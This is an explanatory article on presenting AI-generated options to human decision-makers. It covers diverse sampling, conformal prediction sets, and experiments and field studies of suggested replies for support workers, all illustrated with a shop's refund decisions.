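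Hints in a prompt can also narrow the answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) removed guidance on how to solve a set of math problems from the prompts and counted the different kinds of solution among eight correct answers. The count rose by 0.2 to 0.9 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test on Python problems, removing the guidance and a worked example sharply reduced the number of correct programs. A shop might therefore try leaving out a sample refund letter but should keep the refund policy.

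Software can also remove near-duplicates after the model has written a large pool of drafts. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that points in a similar direction for texts with similar meanings. It then favours sets of drafts that are individually good and point in different directions. For two drafts with quality scores *q*₁ and *q*₂ and similarity *s*, the probability of selecting the pair is proportional to

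*q*₁*q*₂(1 − *s*²)

Suppose all drafts are equally good, two refund offers have a similarity of 0.95, and a refund and a replacement have a similarity of 0.6. The weight is about 0.10 for the two refund offers and 0.64 for the refund and the replacement, so the software is between six and seven times as likely to select the second pair as the first.

Variety of this kind doesn't ensure that the set contains a right answer. On school mathematics problems, the method made the selected solutions more varied, but the chance that at least one was correct barely changed. Embeddings also capture wording and topic better than consequences. The embeddings of an $80 refund offer and an $800 one are almost identical, while those of a chatty and a formal offer of the same $80 may be further apart.

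For a shop with a written policy, it is safer to decide in advance what counts as a different option and allow one option per type of remedy, as Smart Reply allowed one reply per intent. The shop should also exclude remedies it can't offer. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) counts diversity as meaningful only if it widens the range of valid and useful outputs, and offering a voucher that the policy forbids doesn't widen that range.

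### More suggestions, slower emails

Reading options takes time, and *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) measured how much. In the study, 156 people each wrote four short emails with zero, one, three or six suggested phrases shown at a time. The phrases were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

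| Phrases shown at once | Lists from which people used a phrase | Used phrases that people edited | Time to pick a phrase | Time per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 196 s |
| 1 | 10% | 26% | 2.4 s | 188 s |
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 4.0 s | 209 s |
| 6 | 19% | 18% | 5.5 s | 247 s |

When people were shown more phrases, they more often found one they wanted and less often had to change it. But emails took about a minute longer to write with six phrases than with one. The differences in time between zero, one and three phrases were too small to be statistically reliable. Longer lists raised acceptance most among people whose first language was not English, so a support centre with multilingual staff might benefit more from longer lists.

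The gain in ideas is harder to judge. About 22% of participants said the suggestions inspired them, but the suggestions also replaced what people would have written themselves. In birthday emails, phrases containing "lovely" were 14 times as common when people wrote without suggestions. People most often used the phrases at the top of the list, as they had with Smart Reply. Both systems put the most probable suggestion first, so neither result separates the effect of position from the effect of quality.

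GPT-2 wrote much poorer phrases than present-day models do, and Buschek and colleagues displayed the most probable ones without selecting for variety, so their timings are only a rough guide to current products. The trade-off probably remains, because people still have to read each option. At the earlier rate of 50 cents a minute, the extra reading is worth paying for if it prevents a wrong $240 refund, but not if people are only choosing between greetings.

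### Four remedies for one broken lamp

Suppose a customer writes that a $240 lamp arrived with a cracked base and that it is a present for Friday. She has attached no photograph. The shop could give a model her message, the order record, current stock and prices, and the returns policy, with this instruction:

> List up to four remedies that the policy allows for this complaint. Two remedies are different only if the customer receives something different. For each one, state the action in a sentence, give its cost to the shop, quote the exact policy clause that permits it, and include any condition the customer has not yet met and a fact that would make the remedy the wrong choice. If the policy allows fewer than four, list fewer. Do not write the reply to the customer yet.

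With invented prices and policy clauses, shortened here to fit, the employee's screen might show the following.

| Option | Cost | Clause | Wrong if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the lamp once she sends a photograph | $240 | 4.1: refund for damage on arrival; photograph required above $200 | She would rather have a lamp by Friday |
| Send a new lamp by express courier | $155 ($130 lamp, $25 courier) | 4.2: replacement while stock lasts | The courier can't deliver by Friday |
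| Refund 30% and let her keep the lamp | $72 | 4.3: partial refund if the item is safe and usable | The crack exposes the wiring |
| Send a new base | $47 ($35 part, $12 postage) | 4.4: free spare parts for transit damage | She can't fit it herself |
| None of these | – | – | – |

The express replacement looks best. The last column includes a reminder to check the delivery date before promising it and a warning against the $72 refund, which might otherwise attract an employee who has been told to save money. If the model had not accounted for the photograph, the employee could still notice the omission from the quoted clause.

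Ordinary software can do some of the checking before the employee sees the table. It can calculate the costs from the price list, confirm that each quotation appears in the policy and reject two options of the same type. The employee still has to judge whether a clause applies to a cracked base, because the software can't. The software can also change the order of the four remedies from case to case, so the shop can see whether employees tend to click the first one.

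The model writes a reply only after the employee has chosen, so the employee reads one message instead of four. Where the policy allows only a refund, as with orders under $20, the shop could skip the table and show a single draft.

The software should add "None of these" itself, so that the button appears even when the model's confidence in its list is high. Clicking it should open an empty reply and a way to reach a supervisor. An employee would need the button if the customer had also mentioned a cut hand or had asked only where to recycle the lamp. No prompt can guarantee that one of the four remedies is acceptable, but the shop can count how often employees reject them all. If they reject all four in 8% of complaints, coverage is roughly 92%, or lower if busy employees sometimes settle for a poor option.

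## A wildfire game that tested how many options to show

The broken-lamp table listed four remedies, but two or seven might have worked better. A longer list is more likely to contain the right option but is harder to choose from. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off with a computer game in which 1,600 people fought 16,000 simulated wildfires while an AI agent removed some of the possible moves.

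Each game showed a forest as a grid of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. Every turn, the player clicked one burning tile to put it out. The fire could then spread from the remaining burning tiles to healthy neighbours, more easily where there were more trees. A burning tile left alone burned out after three turns. The game ended when nothing was burning, and the player's score was the number of healthy tiles left. Before each turn, the AI agent, a neural network trained on 150,000 games, rated every burning tile. The software then faded the tiles with low ratings, and the player could not click them.

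### How the margin sets the length of the list

The software rescales the agent's ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It keeps every tile whose rating is within a margin ε of the best:

keep option *a* if rating(*a*) ≥ rating(best) − ε

Suppose five burning tiles have ratings of 1.00, 0.96, 0.93, 0.70 and 0. With a margin of 0.1, the player chooses among the first three. With a margin of 0.02, only the best tile remains, so the agent has in effect made the move. With a margin of 1, the player can click any burning tile and the agent has no influence. The margin therefore controls how much of the decision is left to the player, but the number of options still varies from turn to turn, depending on how many tiles have ratings close to the best one.

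The rule in the experiment also added a small random boost to the rating of every tile except the best. Otherwise, a tiny change in the margin could suddenly add or remove a tile. The boost makes average results change gradually as the margin changes, so a result at one margin is also informative about nearby margins.

The search for the best margin relies on this. It divides the range from 0 to 1 in half and collects games played with the margin at the midpoint of each half. It discards a half only if its average result is far below the best one, then splits each remaining part in two and repeats with more games per midpoint. When Straitouri and colleagues tested the search on their experimental data, it got closer to the best result than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 margins. But the run they illustrate allowed 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as their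 participants had played. A shop with a few hundred complaints a month could compare only two or three margins.

The best results came from margins of around 0.1. Players with such a margin lost 29.65% fewer tiles to fire than players who could click any burning tile, and 2.31% fewer than the agent playing alone. If an unaided player lost 40 tiles, a player with the shortened list would lose about 28, and the agent alone about 29. Most of the improvement over unaided people therefore came from the agent, and the people's choices saved less than one additional tile in such a game.

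That last contribution was statistically significant, but the estimate is probably a little too high. The researchers appear to have picked the best margin and measured its advantage on the same games, so part of that advantage is probably luck. Several margins beat the agent, though, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

The method can help someone decide whether to keep a person involved. A margin of 0 is nearly the same as letting the agent play alone, and a margin of 1 is the same as letting the person play alone. If the search finds the best margin, the combination can't do worse on average than either of them. If the best margin is 0, the person adds nothing and full automation would be more accurate.

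Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one toy game, used the same margin in every situation and maximised the average result. A shop, for example, might accept slightly worse average results to avoid a few disastrous refunds.

### Conformal prediction on one complaint

The margin rule compares each option with the best one, but it doesn't guarantee how often the right option will stay on the list. An earlier method, conformal prediction, provides that guarantee by using past cases with known answers to set a cut-off, so that the list contains the right option as often as the designer requires. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed giving experts such a list and requiring them to choose from it.

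Suppose the shop wants the employee's screen to show the right remedy for 90% of complaints, and it knows the right remedy for 99 past complaints.

1. **Score the past cases.** The model gives each remedy a probability. For every past complaint, the shop subtracts the right remedy's probability from 1. If the model gave the right remedy 0.70, the score is 0.30. A score near 1 means that the model was badly wrong.
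2. **Take a quantile.** The shop sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. In general, with *m* past cases and a target of 1 − α, the position is (*m* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the 90th score is 0.85.
3. **Keep every option that passes.** For a new complaint, the shop keeps each remedy with a score of 0.85 or less, which is the same as a probability of at least 0.15.

| Remedy | Probability | Score (1 − probability) | On the list? |
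|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.64 | 0.36 | Yes |
| Replace | 0.21 | 0.79 | Yes |
| Escalate | 0.11 | 0.89 | No |
| Ask for more information | 0.04 | 0.96 | No |

The employee chooses between a refund and a replacement. For another complaint, the list would contain only one remedy if the four probabilities were 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and all four remedies if they were 0.30, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.20. The employee can tell from the length of the list how uncertain the model is. Decision models, which return a probability for each option they receive, can supply these numbers. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a calibration error of 2.0% for one such model.

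The promise of 90% depends on the new complaint coming from the same mix as the 99 old ones. If it does, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible positions among them, and the right remedy passes the cut-off in 90 of those positions. This holds even with a poor model, but the lists get longer, since a poor model produces high scores on past cases and so lowers the probability an option needs.

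The 90% coverage guarantee holds only on average. In the complaint above, the two remaining probabilities add up to 0.85, so if the model is well calibrated, the list has an 85% chance of containing the right remedy. Coverage can also differ between kinds of complaint. If one complaint in ten is unusual, and the list contains the right remedy in 95% of routine complaints but only 45% of unusual ones, overall coverage is still 90%.

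The 99 past complaints may also be an unlucky sample. According to a formula in Straitouri and colleagues' 2022 paper, a shop's actual coverage typically misses the target by about three percentage points with 99 cases and by about one with 999. Adding more past cases doesn't help if the mix of complaints changes, for instance because a new courier breaks more lamps.

### Why a longer list can do worse

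When employees must choose from the list, they decide correctly only if the list contains the right remedy and they pick it. The share of correct decisions is therefore

chance that the set holds the right option × chance that the person then picks it

Suppose, using invented figures, that a list of two remedies includes the right one 90% of the time, and that employees pick it 95% of the time when it is listed. They would then choose the right remedy for 855 of 1,000 complaints (0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855). If a list of five includes the right remedy 98% of the time, but employees pick it only 85% of the time when it is listed, they would choose the right remedy for 833 of 1,000 (0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833).

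| Options shown | Right remedy missing | Right remedy shown but not picked | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 45 | 855 |
| 5 | 20 | 147 | 833 |

The longer list would be better if employees picked the right remedy from it more than 87.2% of the time. A shop can't use the model's scores to work out how often employees will pick correctly. It has to give them lists of different lengths and compare their choices with decisions it knows to be right.

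De Toni, Okati and colleagues use a more detailed version of this calculation in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024). For each option on the list, they multiply the probability that it is right by the probability that the person would pick it if it were right, then add up the results. This shows that the best list doesn't always consist of the options most likely to be right.

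In one example, three options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being correct. The simulated expert never confuses the second with the third but often picks the first by mistake. Lists that start with the most probable option give at most 49% accuracy. If the list shows only the other two, the expert is right whenever one of them is correct, so accuracy rises to 0.35 + 0.25 = 60%.

A shop should hesitate before copying this. If the first option were a refund, every customer who was owed a refund would get something else, even if results improved on average. The example is more helpful for identifying options that employees click whether or not they are right. Such an option probably needs a clearer description, or a condition beside it that the employee has to check.

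Finding the best list is computationally hard when there are many options, but De Toni and colleagues offer a shortcut that performed well with simulated experts. A shop with four remedies doesn't need this shortcut, because software can check all 15 possible lists.

### Confining people to the list

In the wildfire game, players could not click a faded tile even if they were sure that the agent was wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether it is better to let people overrule the list. In their study, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about what was in a photograph.

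The photographs showed 16 kinds of thing, such as a chair, a dog or a truck, and the researchers used versions with enough visual noise to make them hard to recognize. People on their own were right 76.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for the image classifier, which was already old by then. In the strict version of the system, people had to pick from a list produced by conformal prediction. The lenient version added an "Other" button that let them give a different answer.

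People using the strict version were more accurate at every useful setting of the cut-off. The study also confirmed that when the list contained the right answer, people were more likely to find it if the list was shorter, except with easy photographs.

To explain the result, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez counted two kinds of cases in the lenient version. People found a right answer that wasn't on the list in fewer cases than they missed one that was. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because people can also miss the right answer by clicking a wrong one on the list, which the strict version doesn't prevent. Removing the button would have helped only the people who had a list containing the right answer but left it for a wrong one.

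Whether a way out helps depends on how often people use it well. Let *r* be the share of lists without the right remedy for which the employee finds it independently. Let *w* be the share of lists with the right remedy for which an employee who would otherwise have picked it leaves for a wrong one. The way out increases the number of correct decisions if

(1 − coverage) × *r* > coverage × *w*

With 90% coverage and an *r* of 50%, employees rescue 50 complaints in every 1,000, and the button is worth having if *w* is below about 5.6%. With 98% coverage, they rescue only 10, and *w* must be below about 1%. As with single drafts, a better model makes it harder for people's interventions to improve the overall result.

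A strict list may prevent an employee from giving a right answer they would have given alone, because the software has removed it. Average accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls this problem counterfactual harm and shows how to estimate it before anyone uses the system. For example, a shop could take 1,000 complaints that employees settled on their own, generate the lists afterwards, and count the cases in which the employee was right but the list would have left out their answer. If there were 40, the strict list would have caused counterfactual harm in 4% of complaints.

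The estimate assumes that shortening a list never makes a person miss a right answer that is still on it. This is plausible, but nobody can verify it, because the same person can't make the same decision twice under different conditions. Under a weaker assumption that researchers can test in experiments, the 4% becomes a minimum. The three researchers used answers from two earlier experiments and found a trade-off between accuracy and harm. A shop that wants to overrule fewer correct employees may therefore have to accept more errors in total.

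### Whether lists help people decide

Comparing strict with lenient lists does not show whether people need a list at all. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial of 450 people. Each person did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph that appeared for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in a Reddit comment, or saying what type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. A third of the participants got no list, a third always got the model's top three answers, and the rest got conformal lists, which varied in length. Participants with a list could give an answer that was not on it.

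People with conformal lists were more accurate than people with no list on all three tasks, and more accurate than people with a fixed list of three options. The fixed list clearly helped on the emotion and name tasks, but its smaller benefit on photographs could have been due to chance. Since the two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, the advantage of the conformal lists came from their length. Conformal lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 options, and people did best when the model was confident enough to show only one.

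A follow-up on the emotion task supports this. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% when the same model's lists averaged 2.77 options instead of 2.49, but it was still slightly above the 55.4% for lists fixed at three options.

The lists did not reliably save time. People with conformal lists were fastest on two tasks, but on the emotion task people with no list were fastest, perhaps because reading and weighing the suggestions took longer than answering.

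For a company deciding whether to keep a person involved, the most important comparison is between assisted people and the model alone. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, while people with its help were right 59.1% of the time. The model was also more accurate than assisted people on the name task, where it was right 91.1% of the time. People did better only on the photographs, where they beat the model even without a list. The lists improved people's decisions, but full automation would have been more accurate on two of the three tasks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and people would probably add less to current ones.

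Participants knew how often the lists contained the right answer, and those with conformal lists chose from them almost exactly that often. For emotions, both rates were about 92%. The match is consistent with well-judged trust, but it doesn't show that people left the list in the right cases. People with lists tended to do worse than people without them on kinds of object that the model recognised badly, such as batteries and blankets.

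The participants in all these experiments were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Support employees know their shop's policy and may have read the whole message, so they could be better at choosing something outside a bad list. They could also be worse at it if they handle 200 complaints a day and nobody tells them which decisions were wrong.

### Complaints without a fixed list

The photographs in the strict study had 16 possible labels, and one of them was always right. In the wildfire game, every possible move was a burning tile on the screen. A shop has a similarly fixed set of options when its policy allows exactly four remedies. But when a model writes the options itself, the right one may be missing before the software starts removing any.

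No cut-off can solve that problem. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, had language models answer several clarified versions of each question and grouped the answers by meaning. Coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which at least one group matches the right answer. If the model's drafts include the right remedy for only 80% of complaints, a shop can't reach 90% coverage even by showing every draft.

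In Azizi's tests, the lists contained the right answer 65% of the time on average. The models were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current models would presumably do better. A simple classifier given only the question could partly predict whether the list would contain the right answer. For the questions it selected, the average rose to 74%. A shop could use such a classifier to identify complaints for which the list would probably lack a right answer, and send them to an employee without any list, so that three plausible but wrong drafts don't influence the decision.

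Missing answers also interfere with the method's first step. To score a past complaint, the shop needs the probability that the model gave to the right remedy, which doesn't exist if no draft contained that remedy. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) makes this objection to earlier methods, which assumed that sampling would eventually produce an acceptable answer. If the shop drops complaints for which no draft contained the right remedy, its guarantee will cover only the complaints its model can handle.

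Near-duplicates can all fall below the cut-off even when a single version would pass. If the model writes two versions of the replacement offer and its probability of 0.21 splits evenly between them, each gets 0.105. That is below the cut-off of 0.15, so the employee sees only the refund. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested the effect of duplicates on Jev, a commercial decision model. In one set of tests, adding a near-copy of an existing option changed the model's top choice in 14.7% of cases, compared with 1.0% when the researchers simply repeated the request. Some of those changes may have been to the copy itself, which would be harmless, but duplicates are still another reason to allow only one option per type of remedy.

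Many complaints also have more than one acceptable answer. For these cases, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) defines coverage as the list containing at least one acceptable option. This makes the employee's task easier, since if a refund and a replacement would both satisfy the customer, the employee can choose either. But a list that offers only the $240 refund for the broken lamp then counts as a success, even if the customer would have preferred the replacement, which costs the shop $155. The shop would have to score the quality of each outcome, much as the wildfire game counted lost tiles, to measure how much it lost by using the shorter list.

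The shop's records are another weakness. The guarantee assumes that the right answer to every past case is known, but a complaints log shows only what an employee did. If employees have been refunding lamps that they should have replaced, conformal prediction will keep refunds on the list, and the 90% coverage will apply to what employees usually do rather than to the right remedy. A supervisor could avoid this by reviewing a few hundred past complaints without seeing the original outcomes and marking every remedy that would have been acceptable.

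For complaints, the experiments support short lists of varying length better than they support requiring employees to choose from them. The strict version did better where the full set of labels always included the answer, but freely written remedies don't always include the right one. The shop should therefore keep the "None of these" button but could ask for a short reason when an employee clicks it, which might discourage careless clicks. The supervisor can then check a sample of those clicks for cases where a listed remedy was right, and a sample of the other complaints for cases where the employee should have used the button.

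## Suggested replies at a software firm and at Alibaba

Unlike the participants in those experiments, support workers know the product, serve real customers and may earn a bonus for serving them well. Three field studies followed such workers after their employers added suggested replies to the chat window. The workers generally became faster, and beginners gained the most. In two of the studies, the best workers' service got somewhat worse.

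### Two suggestions with one meaning

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company whose customers were small American businesses. Most of the workers were in the Philippines. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and workers spent much of that time finding out what was wrong.

An outside supplier built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and trained it further on past support chats. Each chat was labeled with whether the worker had resolved the issue and how long it took. The supplier also marked the chats of the company's top performers so that the model would learn their habits. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documentation. Only the worker saw the suggestions, which they could send, edit or ignore. If the assistant had too little training data for a situation, it suggested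 nothing, and 30–40% of chats typically had no suggestions.

In one example, a customer describes a problem and the assistant offers the worker two replies. One assures the customer that the worker can help, and the other reads "Happy to help you get this fixed asap". The two replies form an option set, but the worker can choose only the wording, as with three refund offers in different tones.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Every worker first had to attend a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the company had bought a limited number of licences. On average, 5% of a team had access in October 2020 and about 70% in January 2021.

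Because of this delay, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure how each worker's results changed after the worker got access, then subtract the change over the same months among workers who did not have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes seasonal effects, such as tax deadlines, and lasting differences between workers. It would not remove the bias if managers, who chose the order of access, had first given it to people who were about to improve anyway. As a check, the researchers replaced each worker's starting date with the date the worker's team began, and found a larger gain. The company had also run a randomised pilot, but it involved only about 50 people, and the researchers could not identify its control group.

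### Where the 15% came from

Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. The parts of that figure show what kind of improvement it was.

| Measure | Average before access | Change with access |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Share of issues resolved | 82% | +1.3 points (may be chance) |
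| Customers who would recommend the worker, minus those who would not | 80% | No meaningful change |

Cutting a 43-minute chat by 3.7 minutes lets a worker handle about 9% more chats per hour. Chats per hour rose by about 15%, so the remaining 5% or 6% must have come from handling more chats at once or waiting less between them. Better answers contributed little to the increase. In the terms of the earlier arithmetic, the assistant reduced the time per case, but the evidence that it reduced the error rate is weak.

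The gains varied widely between workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked people by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before they got access to the assistant. The lowest fifth went on to resolve 36% more issues per hour. The highest fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts. Less experienced workers also gained more. People in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues per hour, while people with more than a year in the job showed no gain. Workers with two months' experience who had the assistant performed as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it.

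Workers followed 38% of the suggestions on average, counting both direct copies and replies they typed in very similar words. The 20% of workers who followed the fewest in their first month still became 10% more productive, perhaps because they used the documentation links or picked up ideas from suggested replies they did not send. The 20% who followed the most became about 25% more productive. Workers chose how much to follow, so the difference between the two groups may partly reflect differences between the workers themselves.

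The most skilled workers increased their use of suggestions over time as quickly as everyone else, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that good workers are tempted to accept an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply. The supplier trains the model on top performers' chats, so if these workers start sending the model's suggestions, later versions will have less to learn from.

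### What workers could do during an outage

If workers were only copying suggestions, they should have returned to their old speed whenever the assistant failed, which it did several times. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system with a load test, and almost every chat went without suggestions.

When the assistant was down, people who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were. Workers who had followed many suggestions in their first month improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. The researchers attribute the improvement to workers trying a reply and seeing how the customer reacts.

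The result is encouraging but not firm. Outages were rare and did not occur at random. The estimated time savings were also larger during outages (15–25%) than when the assistant was working (10–15%). The missing suggestions alone are unlikely to explain this, so the outage chats were probably of a different kind. The data also cover only how long these chats lasted, so they don't show whether workers had learned to answer correctly without help.

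The time saved also varied with the kind of problem. Workers with the assistant saved about 10% of the usual time on the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, 14% on moderately rare ones and 11% on the rarest. Among topics that were equally common across the company, workers saved the most time on those they had personally handled least. The assistant was therefore most useful when a problem appeared often in the model's training data but was unfamiliar to the worker. At the online shop, this might be the first complaint about a cracked lamp that an employee handles, which is also when the employee is least likely to notice a mistake in the draft.

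### One click, an edit or nothing

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, tested its assistant in a randomised experiment. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,940 support workers at Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. All had been in the job for less than a year, and about four months on average. From January 23 to February 19, 2024, 2,895 workers chosen at random had the assistant and the other 3,045 did not. Both groups handled refunds, exchanges, shipping fees and similar matters that Taobao's chatbot had failed to settle.

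The assistant, which used Alibaba's Qwen language models, wrote a single draft of two lines. One line gave a diagnosis, such as that the customer wanted to know the status of an exchange, and the other proposed a next step, such as speeding up the exchange. The worker could send a suggestion with one click, copy it into the chat box and edit it, or ignore it.

Workers used a suggestion in 21.5% of chats. They sent it unedited in 17.1% of chats and edited it first in 4.4%, a ratio of nearly four to one. Ni and colleagues also calculated a rate for each worker on each day. On average, those daily rates showed 28.7% use and a ratio of about three to one. About 18% of workers never used the assistant, and 6% used it in every chat. Workers with shorter tenure and lower customer ratings tended to use it more.

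Workers may send a one-click reply without checking it. Ni and colleagues compared the issue named in each suggestion with the category the worker recorded at the end of the chat. Workers used the suggestion in 22.8% of chats where the two matched and in 19.1% of chats where they didn't.

The workers used 22.8% of the matching suggestions and 19.1% of the mismatched ones. That small gap is a better guide to how well they told good suggestions from bad ones than the roughly 81% of mismatched suggestions they ignored. They also ignored 77% of the matching suggestions, so most of the 81% reflects a habit of not using the assistant. The gap is still an imperfect guide. Some mismatches were harmless, since vague lines such as "How may I help you?" counted as mismatches unless the customer was writing about the issue for the first time. A worker who accepted a wrong diagnosis might also have recorded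 it as the category, which would have made the error count as a match.

Alibaba also surveyed workers five months later and received 834 valid responses. Two-thirds said they tended to follow the assistant at peak hours or under a heavy workload, when they have the least time to check it. But in the logs, workers used it slightly less when they had more chats open. Later experiments offer better evidence on why people accept wrong suggestions.

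### The effect of access and the effect of use

Because most chats involved no suggestion, Ni and colleagues report two sets of results.

| Outcome | Effect of having access | Effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
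| Customers returning with the same issue within three days | No change | No change |

The effect of access is the difference in results between everyone who had the assistant, including those who ignored it, and everyone who did not. This comparison is simple and trustworthy because Alibaba assigned access at random, and it is the one a company needs when deciding whether to install such a tool. Access saved about 3 seconds on identifying an issue, which took workers 35.5 seconds on average, and about 5 seconds on finishing a chat, which took 466.

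The effect of use cannot come from comparing chats with and without a suggestion, because weaker workers used the assistant more and would make it look harmful. The researchers instead attributed the whole effect of access to the additional use that access caused:

effect of use = effect of access ÷ increase in use

For customer ratings, access raised use by 22.8 percentage points, so the effect of use is 0.042/0.228, or about 0.184. Ni and colleagues did the same calculation for the logarithms of the two times. Each result estimates the change if workers went from using a suggestion in none of their chats to using one in all of them. It applies only to people who took up the assistant when they got it.

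The division is valid only if the assistant has no effect on chats in which the worker doesn't send a suggestion. Workers who never used the assistant showed no significant change, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. A worker who sometimes uses suggestions may, in another chat, read the diagnosis, see that it is right and type a reply from scratch. The study records the assistant as unused in that chat, although it helped. The 27.6% figure for sent suggestions would then include time that workers saved by reading suggestions they didn't send.

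The last row of the table is the most relevant to errors. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within three days, and access to the assistant did not change this. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect larger than about half a percentage point in either direction. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what workers could offer stayed the same throughout. The assistant could help a worker refuse a refund sooner and phrase the refusal better, but the customer still didn't get the refund.

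When workers used suggestions, customers also sent more short replies such as "yes" and "okay" and about 0.1 fewer pictures per chat, compared with an average of 0.9. Ni and colleagues think this means less work for customers, which is reasonable when the diagnosis is right. But a customer who answers "yes" to a plausible diagnosis may be agreeing to a wrong one, which a photograph of, say, a cracked lamp might have corrected.

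### The decline among the best workers

The researchers divided the workers into fifths by average customer rating in the four weeks before the experiment. The changes below are effects of access. A dash marks an estimate that could be due to chance.

| Workers by earlier rating | Chats in which they used a suggestion | Length of chat | Customer rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | −5.7% | +0.812 | – |
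| Second | 25.3% | – | +0.185 | – |
| Third | 21.9% | −2.3% | +0.076 | – |
| Fourth | 18.0% | – | – | – |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | – | −0.283 | +0.9 points |

Both this study and the one at the software firm found that suggestions helped weak workers and slightly harmed strong ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspected that good workers were harmed because they relied on suggestions too much. Ni and colleagues explained the harm differently, because they found that the best workers used suggestions less than the weakest did and were about as selective.

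Their explanation is that the best workers spread their attention more thinly. A Taobao worker has two or three chats open at a time. Among the top fifth, using the assistant increased the time spent away in other chats by 26.9% and the time customers waited for replies by 9%. The delays appeared in the later stages of a chat, after the point where the assistant helps. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later ones did not clearly rise, which suggests that customers gave up waiting and started again. Half of the switches led to a chat at the diagnosis stage, so workers may have used the seconds saved on one diagnosis to begin diagnosing another customer's problem.

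The researchers also tested other explanations. Suggestions shown to the best workers matched the final category about as often as those shown to everyone else. The best workers took about 6.4 seconds to decide whether to use a suggestion, compared with 7.7 among the weakest. They also had no more chats open than equally rated workers without the assistant. Ni and colleagues describe their evidence as consistent with divided attention but not proof of it, which is fair, since the increase in time away is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

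Luck probably also explains part of the pattern. Workers averaged about 37 customer ratings each in those four weeks, few enough for chance to move someone's average by 0.3 points. Some workers were in the lowest fifth after a run of angry customers, and their ratings would have recovered without any assistant. Ratings for some in the highest fifth would likewise have fallen. Comparing each fifth with the control workers in the same fifth would remove this effect, but the regressions appear to use a single time trend for all five groups.

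The size of the estimated effects is a reason to doubt them. They imply that if the weakest workers used a suggestion in every chat, their average rating would rise by 2.1 points, from 2.2 to 4.3. That is a large gain to expect from two lines of text, and it would put them above what the best workers scored before the experiment. For the best workers, the same calculation implies a loss of 1.5 points. If the assistant also led them to neglect their other customers, the harm would extend to chats in which they didn't use it.

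Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether luck could explain their results and found that resolutions per hour rose among weak and strong workers alike. But they did not run that check on the resolution rate or customer satisfaction, where the strong workers had small losses. The benefit to beginners is well supported because it also appears when the software firm's workers are grouped by experience, which does not depend on luck. The harm to the best workers is less certain. A company could test for it by switching the assistant off for a random half of its best workers and comparing how often each half's customers come back.

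### Faster replies after a failed chatbot

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard ran a smaller experiment with 138 support workers and more than 250,000 conversations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers who received suggested replies answered customers 22% faster and sent more messages. Their messages also scored higher for empathy, information and solutions, and empathy improved most. Response time fell by an estimated 70% or so for a hypothetical worker on the first day of the job.

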